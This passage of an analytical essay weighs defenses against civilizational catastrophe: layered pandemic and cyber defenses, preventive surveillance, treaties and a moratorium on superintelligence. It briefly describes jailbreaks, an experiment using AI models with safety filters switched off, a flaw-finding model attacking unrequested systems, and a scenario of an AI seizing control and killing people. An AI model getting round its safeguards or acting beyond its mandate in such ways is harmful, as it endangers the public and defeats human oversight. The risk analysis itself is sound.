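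There may also be little time to do the checking. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) predicts no clear gap between the first AI that can do expert research by itself and the large-scale use of powerful agents. It argues that safety will come from many imperfect layers of protection, before and after release, rather than from a single brilliant idea that an AI scientist could find. Carlsmith is somewhat more hopeful about automating alignment research, and thinks people have "a real shot" at it but many ways to fail.

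### Whether protection takes too much power

The main dispute is whether an AI that could protect the world would have to be so capable that it became what its designers wanted to avoid. Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection to the Nanny implies that it would. Aguirre and Critch hope to prevent this by dividing the work among many tools and institutions, so that no single system has that much power.

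People and AI can divide the work most easily when the task is to invent or advise. An AI can design a vaccine or find flaws in software, and people can then test the result and decide whether to use it. But even research assistants are moving toward the combination Aguirre warns about. The agents in the August 2026 experiment read papers, wrote code and chose their own experiments for up to two days. People could limit what such agents do outside the laboratory, but someone who wanted a more autonomous system could remove the limits.

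Forcing people to stop is different, because a protector has to be stronger than whoever it is trying to stop. Ordinary police with good narrow AI might be strong enough to stop a terrorist group with a laboratory, but they almost certainly could not stop a hostile superintelligence. The protector therefore needs to be more capable as the strongest AI outside its control becomes more capable. A limited AI could protect the world for as long as every other AI is limited too, so it would have to help people find and stop each attempt to build a stronger one.

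## Testing technical defenses against pandemics and cyberattacks

A technical defense makes an attack fail, so unlike a guardian, it does not have to overpower the attacker. Clean indoor air protects people from an engineered virus even if nobody knows who released it, and a hacker cannot exploit a program that has no flaws. If such defenses became good enough, the world could live with its dangerous technologies without a superintelligent ruler or an all-seeing police force.

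### The offense-defense balance

The offense-defense balance is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. Political scientists often express it as a ratio of costs. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1 in the defender's favor.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, object that a fixed ratio ignores the amount of money involved, since it implies that $6 million will always beat $2 million. They start instead from a function F(A, D), which gives the attacker's expected success when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D. For a chosen level of success, the balance is then

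R(D) = D / (the smallest A that achieves that success)

A higher R means an easier attack. R is one third in the example, but it may differ when the defender spends $2 million.

A wall along half a border is of little use because attackers can walk around it, so building the second half adds far more protection than building the first. Before the Second World War, France fortified part of its eastern border with the Maginot Line but did not extend it along the border with Belgium, partly because of the cost. Germany's plan of attack exploited the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would plausibly have done notably better if France and Germany had both spent twice as much.

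Their simple models of ground invasions and of attacks on software show the same pattern. When both sides spend little, extra spending helps the attacker, who finds more gaps, but it helps the defender once the defender can cover nearly everything. They think that drone swarms may follow this pattern too, but that missile defense probably does not.

A technology can favor the defender and still leave the world in danger. A defense that stops 99 out of 100 attacks would be excellent in an ordinary war. But if there are ten attacks a year and one success is enough to end civilization, that defense would fail after about ten years on average.

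### Building the protection first

In 2002, Bostrom proposed the principle of differential technological development, which holds that people should slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up those that protect against natural hazards or other technologies. The principle makes sense even if people will eventually invent everything they can, because the order in which they invent things still matters. For example, he would discourage research that makes uranium easier to enrich and encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks.

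Even a delay of a few years can help. Some new weapons would at first be too hard to use for anyone but specialists in certain laboratories. Employers could screen those specialists closely while others prepared a more lasting defense. But Bostrom does not think the principle is enough where defenses remain much harder to develop than weapons.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, launched a program based on the principle in a 2023 essay. Its name, d/acc, stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" (Buterin 2025, *d/acc*). He wants inventors to concentrate on physical, biological, cyber and "info" defense, the last meaning protection against scams and manipulation.

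Unlike Bostrom's principle, the program requires that a defense not give more power to a central authority. Buterin argues that central authorities are often the source of the danger, and points out that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid-19 was airborne. He also thinks free societies do best where defense is easy. Where it is hard, he expects a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest. In another essay, *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) recommends that people "armor the sheep" more and "hunt down all the wolves" less.

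Under decentralized defense, however, millions of owners each decide whether to protect their own buildings and computers. Many will not bother, and attackers look for the unprotected ones. Buterin suggests making people legally liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give owners a reason to secure their equipment, but after a large enough catastrophe there may be no working courts to enforce the law. It would work better if it also punished weak security before a catastrophe happened.

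### How strong a defense must be

Suppose someone makes a serious attempt to cause a catastrophe once every ten years on average, and four independent layers of defense each stop 70 percent of the attempts that reach them. An attempt gets through all four with probability 0.3⁴, or 0.81 percent, so the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.1 × 0.0081, or about 0.08 percent.

Four mediocre layers of defense cut the risk about 120-fold, to 0.08 percent. But that is also Toby Ord's estimate of the present yearly risk from everything except AI, and the standard for ending the danger is about 0.001 percent.

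| Layers | Share each layer stops | Shared weakness | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70 percent | None | 0.08 percent |
| 8 | 70 percent | None | 0.0007 percent |
| 4 | 90 percent | None | 0.001 percent |
| 4 | 70 percent | Defeats every layer in 5 percent of attempts | 0.58 percent |
| 4 | 90 percent | Defeats every layer in 5 percent of attempts | 0.50 percent |

If the layers share no weakness, raising the share of attempts each one stops from 70 to 90 percent is enough to meet the standard. If they do share one, the same improvement achieves almost nothing, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from attempts that bypass every layer. Adding a fifth layer without that weakness would be far better. Even if it stopped only 70 percent of attempts, it would cut the risk from 0.58 to 0.17 percent.

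In practice, layers of defense are likely to share weaknesses. Several may run on the same software or depend on the same government, and a well-informed attacker will choose a method that several layers handle badly. The figures that assume layers fail independently are therefore best read as the most that a set of defenses could achieve.

### Technologies nobody has foreseen

These calculations assume that people know what they are defending against. With an unknown technology, devastating civilization might take one attack or a great many. Bostrom treats each order of magnitude for the number of attacks needed as roughly equally likely, so he thinks halving the number of willing attackers would barely lower the risk.

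The same reasoning applies to a defense that stops some of the attacks. Suppose that a new technology would lead to a million attacks, and that it takes somewhere between one and a million successful attacks to devastate civilization. That range covers six orders of magnitude (one to ten, ten to a hundred, and so on), and suppose the number needed is equally likely to fall in each. A defense that stops half the attacks saves civilization only if the number needed is above 500,000. Halving the attacks reduces them by 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so the defense removes 0.3/6, or about 5 percent, of the risk.

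A defense that stops all but one attack in a thousand covers three of the six orders of magnitude, so it removes half the risk. The 180-fold cut that would be enough for known dangers removes only about 38 percent. To remove 90 percent of the risk, a defense would have to stop all but about four attacks in a million.

The even spread reflects ignorance, and Bostrom offers it only as a reasonable starting point. The calculation also leaves out the value of delay. Still, it shows a limit of specialized defenses, since a filter designed for viruses may do nothing against the next invention. Spare food and local production would help survivors of almost any disaster but would not prevent one.

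### What each layer stops in a pandemic

Pandemics suit layered defense well, because a disease has to pass through many steps before it can kill millions.

| Layer | What it stops | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | People who need a supplier to get dangerous genetic material | When people no longer need a supplier |
| Early detection in sewage, air or patients | Outbreaks that would spread unnoticed | When nobody acts on the warning |
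| Masks and other protective equipment | Infection of the person wearing it | When people lack it or take it off |
| Air filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light | Airborne spread indoors | Outdoors, in untreated buildings and for diseases that spread in other ways |
| Fast vaccines | Illness, and often spread, among people who have had them | Before the doses arrive |

Screening is the only one of these layers that acts before anyone is infected. Companies that synthesize DNA check who their customers are and what they order. Bostrom would go further and have a few closely monitored companies provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that individuals could not buy their own machines.

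The other layers slow the disease down or limit the harm it does. An epidemic shrinks only if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, but layers that only slow its growth still make the others more effective. For example, if a vaccine reaches people 100 days after the first 100 cases and cases double every 5 days, there will be about 100 million cases when it arrives. If masks and clean air stretch the doubling time to 20 days, there will be about 3,200.

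Buterin estimates that better air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, fast testing and isolation by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defenses in the airways by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, and he gives a range of 10 to 20. He thinks this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. One person with measles usually infects 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune, so a 20-fold cut would stop it but a 10-fold cut would not.

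The estimate also depends on how many places have the equipment. If only half of all infections happen in buildings with clean air, a fourfold cut there reduces total transmission by a factor of only 1.6, and the combined reduction in transmission falls from a factor of 18 to about 7. That would still be enough to stop many diseases, but not measles or an engineered virus that spread as easily.

### Keeping pace with a hostile AI

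Buterin made this estimate in reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, an AI that has gained control of the world kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay about where they are today. Yet in the same scenario, medicine can cure cancer and even aging by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

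This is a good objection to any argument that counts only the attacker's new tools. Buterin admits, though, that his defenses would work only if three conditions held:

- Local authorities, human or artificial, run physical security, and the leading AI does not control them all.
- The leading AI cannot hack everyone's defenses at once.
- It does not control information so completely that nobody wants to build defenses.

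An AI that ruled the world would probably have broken the first condition, so the defenses have to be in place, under many different owners, before any system becomes that powerful. The attacker also chooses when to strike and has no reason to wait until the defenses are finished.

Buterin says such a war would still be extremely dangerous, and he does not claim that people would win it cleanly. He hopes that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose. That seems plausible for an AI with long-term plans, but the risk of failure would not deter the apocalyptic residual, whose members accept their own destruction.

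The greatest difficulty is that superintelligence may arrive within years, before anyone can build all these defenses. In his essay on d/acc, Buterin says he finds this criticism the most compelling. If liability laws were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. In the reply to *AI 2027*, he also favors slowing superintelligence down. He evidently does not expect defense alone to be enough if superintelligence comes soon.

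### What forecasters expect from AI and biology

AI could increase the number of attempts these layers have to stop. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters to estimate the risk for 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The participants gave estimates with and without various advances in large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots.

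The table gives the median expert's answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The last column shows the cumulative risk over a century if each risk stayed constant.

| Situation | Yearly risk | Chance of at least one such epidemic in a century |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3 percent | 26 percent |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5 percent | 78 percent |
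| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25 percent | 72 percent |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4 percent | 33 percent |

The safeguards would require developers to keep their most capable models closed and protect them from "jailbreaks", tricks that make a model ignore its rules. The law would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts thought these measures would remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI had added. But the total risk would fall only about threefold, because the measures would do little about the 0.3 percent risk that already existed.

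The first safeguard may also be short-lived. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models lag the best closed ones by about four months. Anyone can download an open model and remove its restrictions. If the same lag applies to biology, keeping a dangerous ability in closed models delays its spread by a few months, and after that most of the protection has to come from screening and the physical layers.

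These percentages do not measure the risk of civilization ending. A hundred thousand deaths is about one twelve-thousandth of the 1.2 billion that would count as civilizational devastation. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI help with making pathogens and planning attacks might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15 to 1 percent. That would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, or about 1.4 million for each additional epidemic. An epidemic of that size would be terrible, but civilization would survive it. The paper projects higher damages if AI or other tools also help discover new viruses.

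### What happened in the laboratory

Most participants in the 2025 study thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. According to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, o3 beat 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. By the estimates of the study's experts, that should have raised the yearly risk to 1.5 percent. But a model that can answer questions about laboratory work may not be able to help a beginner do it.

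Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to work on five tasks that modeled the process of building a virus. Everyone worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no scientific instruction. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and leading AI models with their safety filters switched off, while the rest could use only the internet.

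Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant, but there were only nine successes, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps and succeeded more often in four of the five tasks. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

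The trial also shows that inexperience is not an absolute barrier, since a few beginners succeeded without AI or a teacher. But Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, so the trial provides no evidence against controls on supplies.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict the outcome. The median guess was that 27 percent of the AI group would succeed, about five times the actual figure. The virologists were the least accurate, at 40 percent. In a second survey, taken after the forecasters saw the results, their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Most respondents either lowered their estimate or left it unchanged.

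Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the risk if a later trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed. The median estimate was 0.7 percent, roughly double. The forecasters apparently think attacks depend on much besides laboratory skill, such as the will to carry one out. The actual trial is a reason to doubt the most alarming estimates for 2025, but the models it tested are now more than a year old, and AI has improved quickly since.

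### Whether these layers could end the danger

Ord estimates the risk from engineered pandemics at 0.034 percent a year. Reducing it to 0.001 percent would take a 34-fold cut, and pandemics alone would then account for all the risk that the standard allows from all dangers combined. The safeguards in the 2025 study cut the risk of an epidemic about threefold. If they had the same effect on the worst pandemics, and if clean air, protective equipment and vaccines together eliminated nine tenths of the remaining risk, the total cut would be about 31-fold. That is close to the 34-fold cut needed, but only on optimistic assumptions.

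Screening and restrictions on AI models can limit the danger but not end it. They work as long as dangerous abilities depend on a few suppliers, and technology tends to make such abilities cheaper and more widely available. Each new disease also requires a new vaccine.

Cleaning the air with filters and lamps works even on viruses that nobody has identified. Cities that built sewers and clean water systems in the 19th century got rid of cholera, and they have maintained those systems ever since because people want clean water anyway. Air cleaning could last in the same way if it prevented enough colds and flu to pay for itself. It is the best candidate for ending the danger from airborne diseases, though not from diseases that spread by other routes.

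### Finding the flaws first

A repaired flaw in software stays repaired, which gives defenders a great advantage. Buterin therefore expects cybersecurity to favor defense strongly in the end, though he admits that he is more optimistic than most experts in the field. A bug finder that only attackers had would be a disaster for a while, but if everyone has it, developers can use it to find and remove bugs before they release a program.

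The path to that outcome could be dangerous. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, both sides search for them equally well, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker still needs only one flaw that the defender has missed.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows, on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.1 | 10 percent |
| 1 percent | 1 | 63 percent |
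| 10 percent | 9 | Over 99.9 percent |
| 50 percent | 25 | Practically certain |
| 90 percent | 9 | Over 99.9 percent |
| 99 percent | 1 | 63 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 0.1 | 10 percent |

Garfinkel and Dafoe describe this pattern, in which better tools help the attacker at first and the defender later. But even when both sides find 99 percent of the flaws, the attacker still has a better than even chance of getting in, so the defense has to be nearly perfect to be safe.

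Buterin thinks it can be, at least for the systems that matter most. He expects some bugs to remain because people find it hard to specify exactly what they want a program to do, and others because companies will keep choosing new features over security. He argues that neither reason applies to the few systems that keep people alive. Engineers could prove mathematically that those systems lack certain kinds of flaw, though so far they can do this only for quite short programs. They would also need hardware they could verify, because even a perfect program isn't secure on a chip that someone has tampered with.

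### A head start of four months

As AI tools improve, software will probably move down that table, passing through the dangerous middle rows. In July 2025, Buterin wrote that the length of tasks AI can complete on its own had recently been doubling about every seven months.

One answer is to give trusted defenders the strongest tools first, so they can repair flaws before attackers have equally good ones. Defenders would also have to guard against the tools themselves, since a model that is good at finding flaws might attack systems nobody asked it to attack.

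If open models catch up after about four months, defenders have about a four-month head start. An AI may find flaws within hours or days, but every owner then has to install the repair. If half of the remaining vulnerable computers get the repair each month, about 6 percent are still exposed after four months. If the repair takes four months to reach the first half, 50 percent are still exposed. Four months is probably enough for phones and large online services, which update themselves, but too short for hospital equipment and power plants, where an update may mean shutting something down and testing it again.

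Defenders also need a new head start with every new model. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and defenders can find 90 percent of them when attackers can find 10 percent. If the two sides search independently, the attackers will know of about one flaw that the defenders have missed. If the attackers later reach 90 percent and the defenders 99, the number is still about one. A constant lead can therefore keep the danger from growing without removing it.

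For most of the world's software, early access limits the danger but does not end it. Ending it would require proving that the programs that control vital services are secure, and running them on secure hardware. That may be achievable for a small core of systems, and it would also help against pandemics. Disease sensors, DNA screening and vaccine factories all depend on computers, so a single intruder could disable several layers of defense at once, though ordinary masks would still work.

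## Testing policing, treaties and restraint

Some attacks have no technical defense. Clean air doesn't protect against a nuclear explosion, and nobody can design a filter for a weapon that doesn't exist yet. In such cases, protection means stopping people before they act or getting governments to agree to ban the weapon. Police and diplomats have done this kind of work for centuries without a superintelligence, but never well enough to end the danger.

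### Two gaps in government

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. People could restrict technology, change what they want, police each other far more effectively, or govern the world as a whole. He thinks restricting technology in general is hopeless, since it would mean ending inventive activity almost everywhere, and he counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in its own right. He also expects little from changing people's motives. That leaves two general remedies:

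- **Extremely effective preventive policing**, which could stop practically any individual or small group from doing something highly illegal, including people whom no punishment deters.
- **Strong global governance**, which could reliably settle the most serious disputes and coordination problems between states, even where a state has strong reasons to cheat or refuse to sign.

Policing deals with terrorists, and global governance deals with hostile states and worldwide pollution. Some dangers need both. If one person could release a pathogen that kills billions, every country would have to watch its own population. A country that refused, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would endanger all the others.

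A policing system would have to cover almost everyone. Suppose would-be mass murderers are spread evenly around the world, and the police catch all of them except those in countries outside the system. To cut the number of attacks 180-fold, the system would have to cover all but about 45 million of the world's eight billion people. A single country the size of Spain could prevent that reduction by staying out, even before any plotters moved there.

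### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could see into every cell. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI analyzes the video and sound in real time and classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the feed. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human overseers monitor the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers what else a government could do with such a system.

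He calculates that monitoring the whole world at about $140 per person a year would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP. That is $1.12 trillion a year for eight billion people. He thinks the system would plausibly save money at that price by preventing ordinary crime. The $140 figure is the price at which the system becomes affordable, not an estimate of its current cost. The extreme case in *AGI and Lock-in*, in which an AI as capable as a human watches each person, would have cost about $87,600 per person a year in 2022. At the rates of decline given there, that cost would fall to $140 between 2033 and 2058. The Panopticon might be affordable sooner, since most of its AI only has to detect that something looks odd.

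The officers could cost more than the cameras. If the AI raised one false alarm per person per year and an officer spent five minutes on each, the world would need about 330,000 full-time officers. One false alarm per person per day would take about 120 million officers, who would cost nearly $5 trillion a year at $20 an hour.

### What this does to the word "only"

The Panopticon uses AI but not superintelligence, and people make the decisions. The world authority could also be human. Bostrom writes that his hypothesis would be satisfied if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a rescue plan in an emergency. He concludes that the two remedies together would stabilize most vulnerabilities and make it safe to continue developing technology.

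Superintelligence is not the only way out if human police and a human world authority would work as well as Torres assumes the guardian would. If they prevented every war, attack, ruinous kind of pollution and reckless AI project, they would leave the natural risks in Toby Ord's table, which add up to only about one in 5,000 a century. Unforeseen accidents would add to that, but the total could plausibly stay within the allowance of one in a thousand.

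A defender of Torres can reply that no human institution would last 100,000 years. That is a strong objection to any plan that relies on human staff, but not to one that uses AI workers about as intelligent as people. The defender can also say that nobody should trust humans with this much power. That worry is reasonable, but it supports a superintelligent ruler only if people could verify the machine's loyalty more reliably than that of human officials.

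The Panopticon watches people through the tags they wear, so it would miss a misaligned AI in a data center. To close this serious gap, the police would also have to watch data centers and stop dangerous projects before any AI became too capable for them to handle.

### Acting before the threat appears

Bostrom doubts that waiting for a specific threat before building the system would be a workable compromise, because the warning could be very short. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it for mass murder. Building a reliable surveillance system would take many years, on top of the time needed to win political support. Treaties are slow too, since by the time one reluctant country agrees to join, another may have changed its mind.

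Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that somebody discovers such a method, and the system takes ten years to build. If the world starts building now, there is about a 10 percent chance that the discovery comes before the system is ready. If the world waits for the discovery, it will have to survive ten years without protection. Bostrom therefore suggests that states could build the capacity in advance and leave most of it unused.

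### The nuclear record

His main evidence that states act slowly is the Cold War. For decades, both superpowers accepted that an accident or a crisis could destroy them. Giving up most of their nuclear weapons would have reduced the danger substantially and saved money, since the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms. Instead, they expanded their arsenals to as many as 70,000 warheads by 1986, and decades of effort have achieved only limited disarmament.

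Experts disagree about how close this came to disaster. One estimate that Bostrom cites, based on a record of near misses, puts the superpowers' chance of avoiding nuclear war at less than 50 percent. Even odds over the roughly 45 years of the Cold War correspond to a yearly risk of 1.5 percent. President Kennedy thought the Cuban missile crisis alone had between a one in three and a one in two chance of leading to war. Other scholars, such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the risk was always very low. If they are right, the slow progress is weaker evidence, because governments had less reason to hurry. Bostrom considers this possibility but calls it shaky ground on which to rest the fate of civilization.

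The record is also better than his summary suggests. Nuclear arsenals have shrunk by more than four fifths since 1986, and treaties helped keep the number of nuclear states to nine. Bostrom himself mentions the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. So governments can cooperate against a shared danger, at least where substitutes are cheap or the weapon is hard to make. Neither condition would hold for an easily made pathogen that gave its owner a military advantage.

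### The price of being watched

Bostrom lists the main drawbacks of his remedies only briefly because he thinks they are already well known. Surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion, or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. People who believed everything was on the record might stop saying anything unusual. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, he writes, "it could be game over for political progress".

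A system on standby carries some of the same danger, because whoever takes power later only has to switch it on. Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. He expects that after terrorists had destroyed a few cities, the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If there were 8,000 real plotters, 800,000 innocent people would be imprisoned.

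Ord's figures imply a yearly risk of 0.08 percent when AI is excluded. Even if surveillance removed all of that risk, it would do more harm than good if its yearly chance of producing a permanent tyranny were above 0.08 percent. To meet the standard for ending the danger, that chance would have to be about 80 times lower, or about once in 100,000 years. Governments have turned into dictatorships far more often than that, although none of those dictatorships had the technology to make itself permanent.

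The power could be narrower than the Panopticon. Bostrom's argument supports only the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, and to settle disputes that might otherwise devastate civilization. He recommends starting with partial measures, such as tracking laboratory equipment and background checks for people who work with dangerous pathogens. American laboratories already vet these workers, but nobody coordinates the rules worldwide, so a terrorist can look for a country with weaker ones.

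Another safeguard is a time limit. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends that major new laws and institutions expire after, say, 20 years unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson argued for 19 years. The founders of Intelsat, an international project to build a communications satellite network, began with interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Expiry dates make mistakes easier to abandon, but they also limit how long protection can last. If each 20-year renewal had a 99 percent chance of success, the protection would probably lapse within about 1,400 years.

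### Checking for danger without seeing everything else

Bostrom thinks better design could make surveillance harder to abuse. Under "structured transparency", several independent parties must give permission before the system operates, and each official sees only the information that a particular decision requires. For example, when the AI flags something suspicious, it could send an anonymized recording to 100 randomly chosen citizens. The authorities would receive the original only if at least ten of the citizens thought it deserved investigation.

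Requiring more people to agree makes abuse harder, but it also makes justified searches easier to block. Suppose five independent bodies each hold a key to the system. Each has a 10 percent chance of approving an abusive search and a 5 percent chance of refusing a justified one.

| Keys needed | Chance that an abusive search goes ahead | Chance that a justified search fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41 percent | Practically zero |
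| 3 of 5 | 0.9 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001 percent | 23 percent |

Three keys look like a good compromise as long as the five bodies are independent, because a ruling party that controlled three of them would control the system.

Bostrom thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to building a system that is effective and still somewhat resistant to abuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it. Its builders could corrupt it, or its flaws might appear only after years of normal use. Even if it worked perfectly, governments elsewhere could copy it without the safeguards.

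### The case for a moratorium on superintelligence

Enforcing a ban doesn't require watching everyone on Earth if the most dangerous project needs enormous data centers that few organizations can afford. This makes a ban on superintelligence much easier to police than one on pathogens, at least for now.

In July 2026, Toby Ord argued for such a ban. He prefers a moratorium to a pause because a pause implies that development will restart automatically, while lifting a moratorium requires someone to make a convincing case. He has not settled where to draw the line. Governments could cap AI capabilities, limit how much they grow each year, or restrict how much computing power companies use to automate AI research.

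Ord's argument is partly about consent. Even a 1 percent chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and he thinks people who impose such a risk on strangers should meet ordinary standards of evidence. If less than half of humanity wanted superintelligence, he thinks, building it would be extremely hard to justify. He also puts more faith in moral norms than most writers on AI do. Around 1900, many intellectuals assumed that people would breed genetically superior humans once they knew how. Scientists have since gained much of that ability, but hardly anyone uses it, mainly because people think it is wrong. A similar norm against building superintelligence would not stop the few people who want to destroy civilization, but it could work as long as building one takes hundreds of willing researchers.

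MIRI is more urgent. It calls extinction the most likely outcome if anyone soon builds superintelligence with methods like today's, and wants a collectively enforced worldwide moratorium "as soon as we can, for as long as necessary". More than 50,000 people signed an earlier open letter from the Future of Life Institute in favor of a moratorium, according to the Center for AI Safety.

### What anyone has promised to do

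AI companies and governments moved toward restraint in 2026, but mostly in words. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). The statement, reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It does not call for a stop or pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, and it leaves open when the tools should be used.

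In September, the lead sponsors of three state AI laws went further and urged the companies to slow down together. They wrote in a letter (New York State Assembly, 2026) that coordinated pacing was "likely the only" mechanism able to prevent a catastrophe. A few days later, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinate the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperate globally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police".

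The United States and China also agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

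| Step | What it commits anyone to do |
|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing. It is a request to the US government |
| State lawmakers' letter | Nothing. It is a request to the companies |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators |
| White House accord | Six companies have promised controls and audits, with no legal force |
| US-China dialogue | Talks, an incident channel and a political understanding on military AI |

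None of these steps limits how capable an AI anyone may build. The incident channel is probably the most useful, because it could keep either side from mistaking a runaway AI for an enemy attack. The understanding on military decisions could also lower the risk of war, but neither side has said how it would check the other's weapons. Trump has been reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve the American lead.

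### Whether rivals would keep an agreement

Companies and countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by racing while the others hold back, though all would be better off if everyone held back than if everyone raced. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), those who signed "Pacing the Frontier" say that no company can risk slowing down alone.

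Forethought is somewhat hopeful that countries would restrain themselves. Most leaders would not want an economy that doubled every six months, because it could sweep them from power. Each side would also probably discover the other's cheating through spies, so the two would be playing a repeated game. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 points a year to each side, a race is worth 1, and cheating is worth 5 until the other side notices. Compared with mutual restraint, a country that cheats for a year gains 2 points and then loses 2 every year afterward, so it would soon have been better off not cheating. But this reasoning fails if a one-year lead is enough to win for good, which many people expect of superintelligence.

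An agreement therefore depends on how quickly each side can detect cheating. Ord thinks people give up on verification too soon. During the Cold War, the superpowers sawed bombers in half and left the pieces on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. Rivals could similarly destroy equal numbers of AI chips, inspect each other's data centers, or build chips that report their location. Destroying chips would have a less lasting effect than destroying bombers, though, because better software lets the remaining chips do more. Any cap on computing power would have to fall as software improved. Forethought doubts that laws could easily slow software progress, and thinks it would be easier to limit things that inspectors can see, such as new chip factories and power stations.

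One alternative is to let a single country or international project develop superintelligence slowly while the others hold back. Forethought suggests that the United States could offer China a share of the power and the benefits, since 80 percent of very large gains is better than an 80 percent chance of all of them. But whoever ran the project might end up ruling the world, so Forethought prefers versions that divide power among several companies or democratic countries, or a fully global project.

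### Whether waiting makes the world safer

A moratorium leaves the world exposed to other dangers for longer. If the risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI is 0.08 percent a year, it comes to about 1.6 percent over a twenty-year wait. Waiting would clearly be worthwhile if safety research during those years cut the risk from unaligned AI from Ord's estimate of 10 percent to 5 percent. McAleese's comparison also supports short delays.

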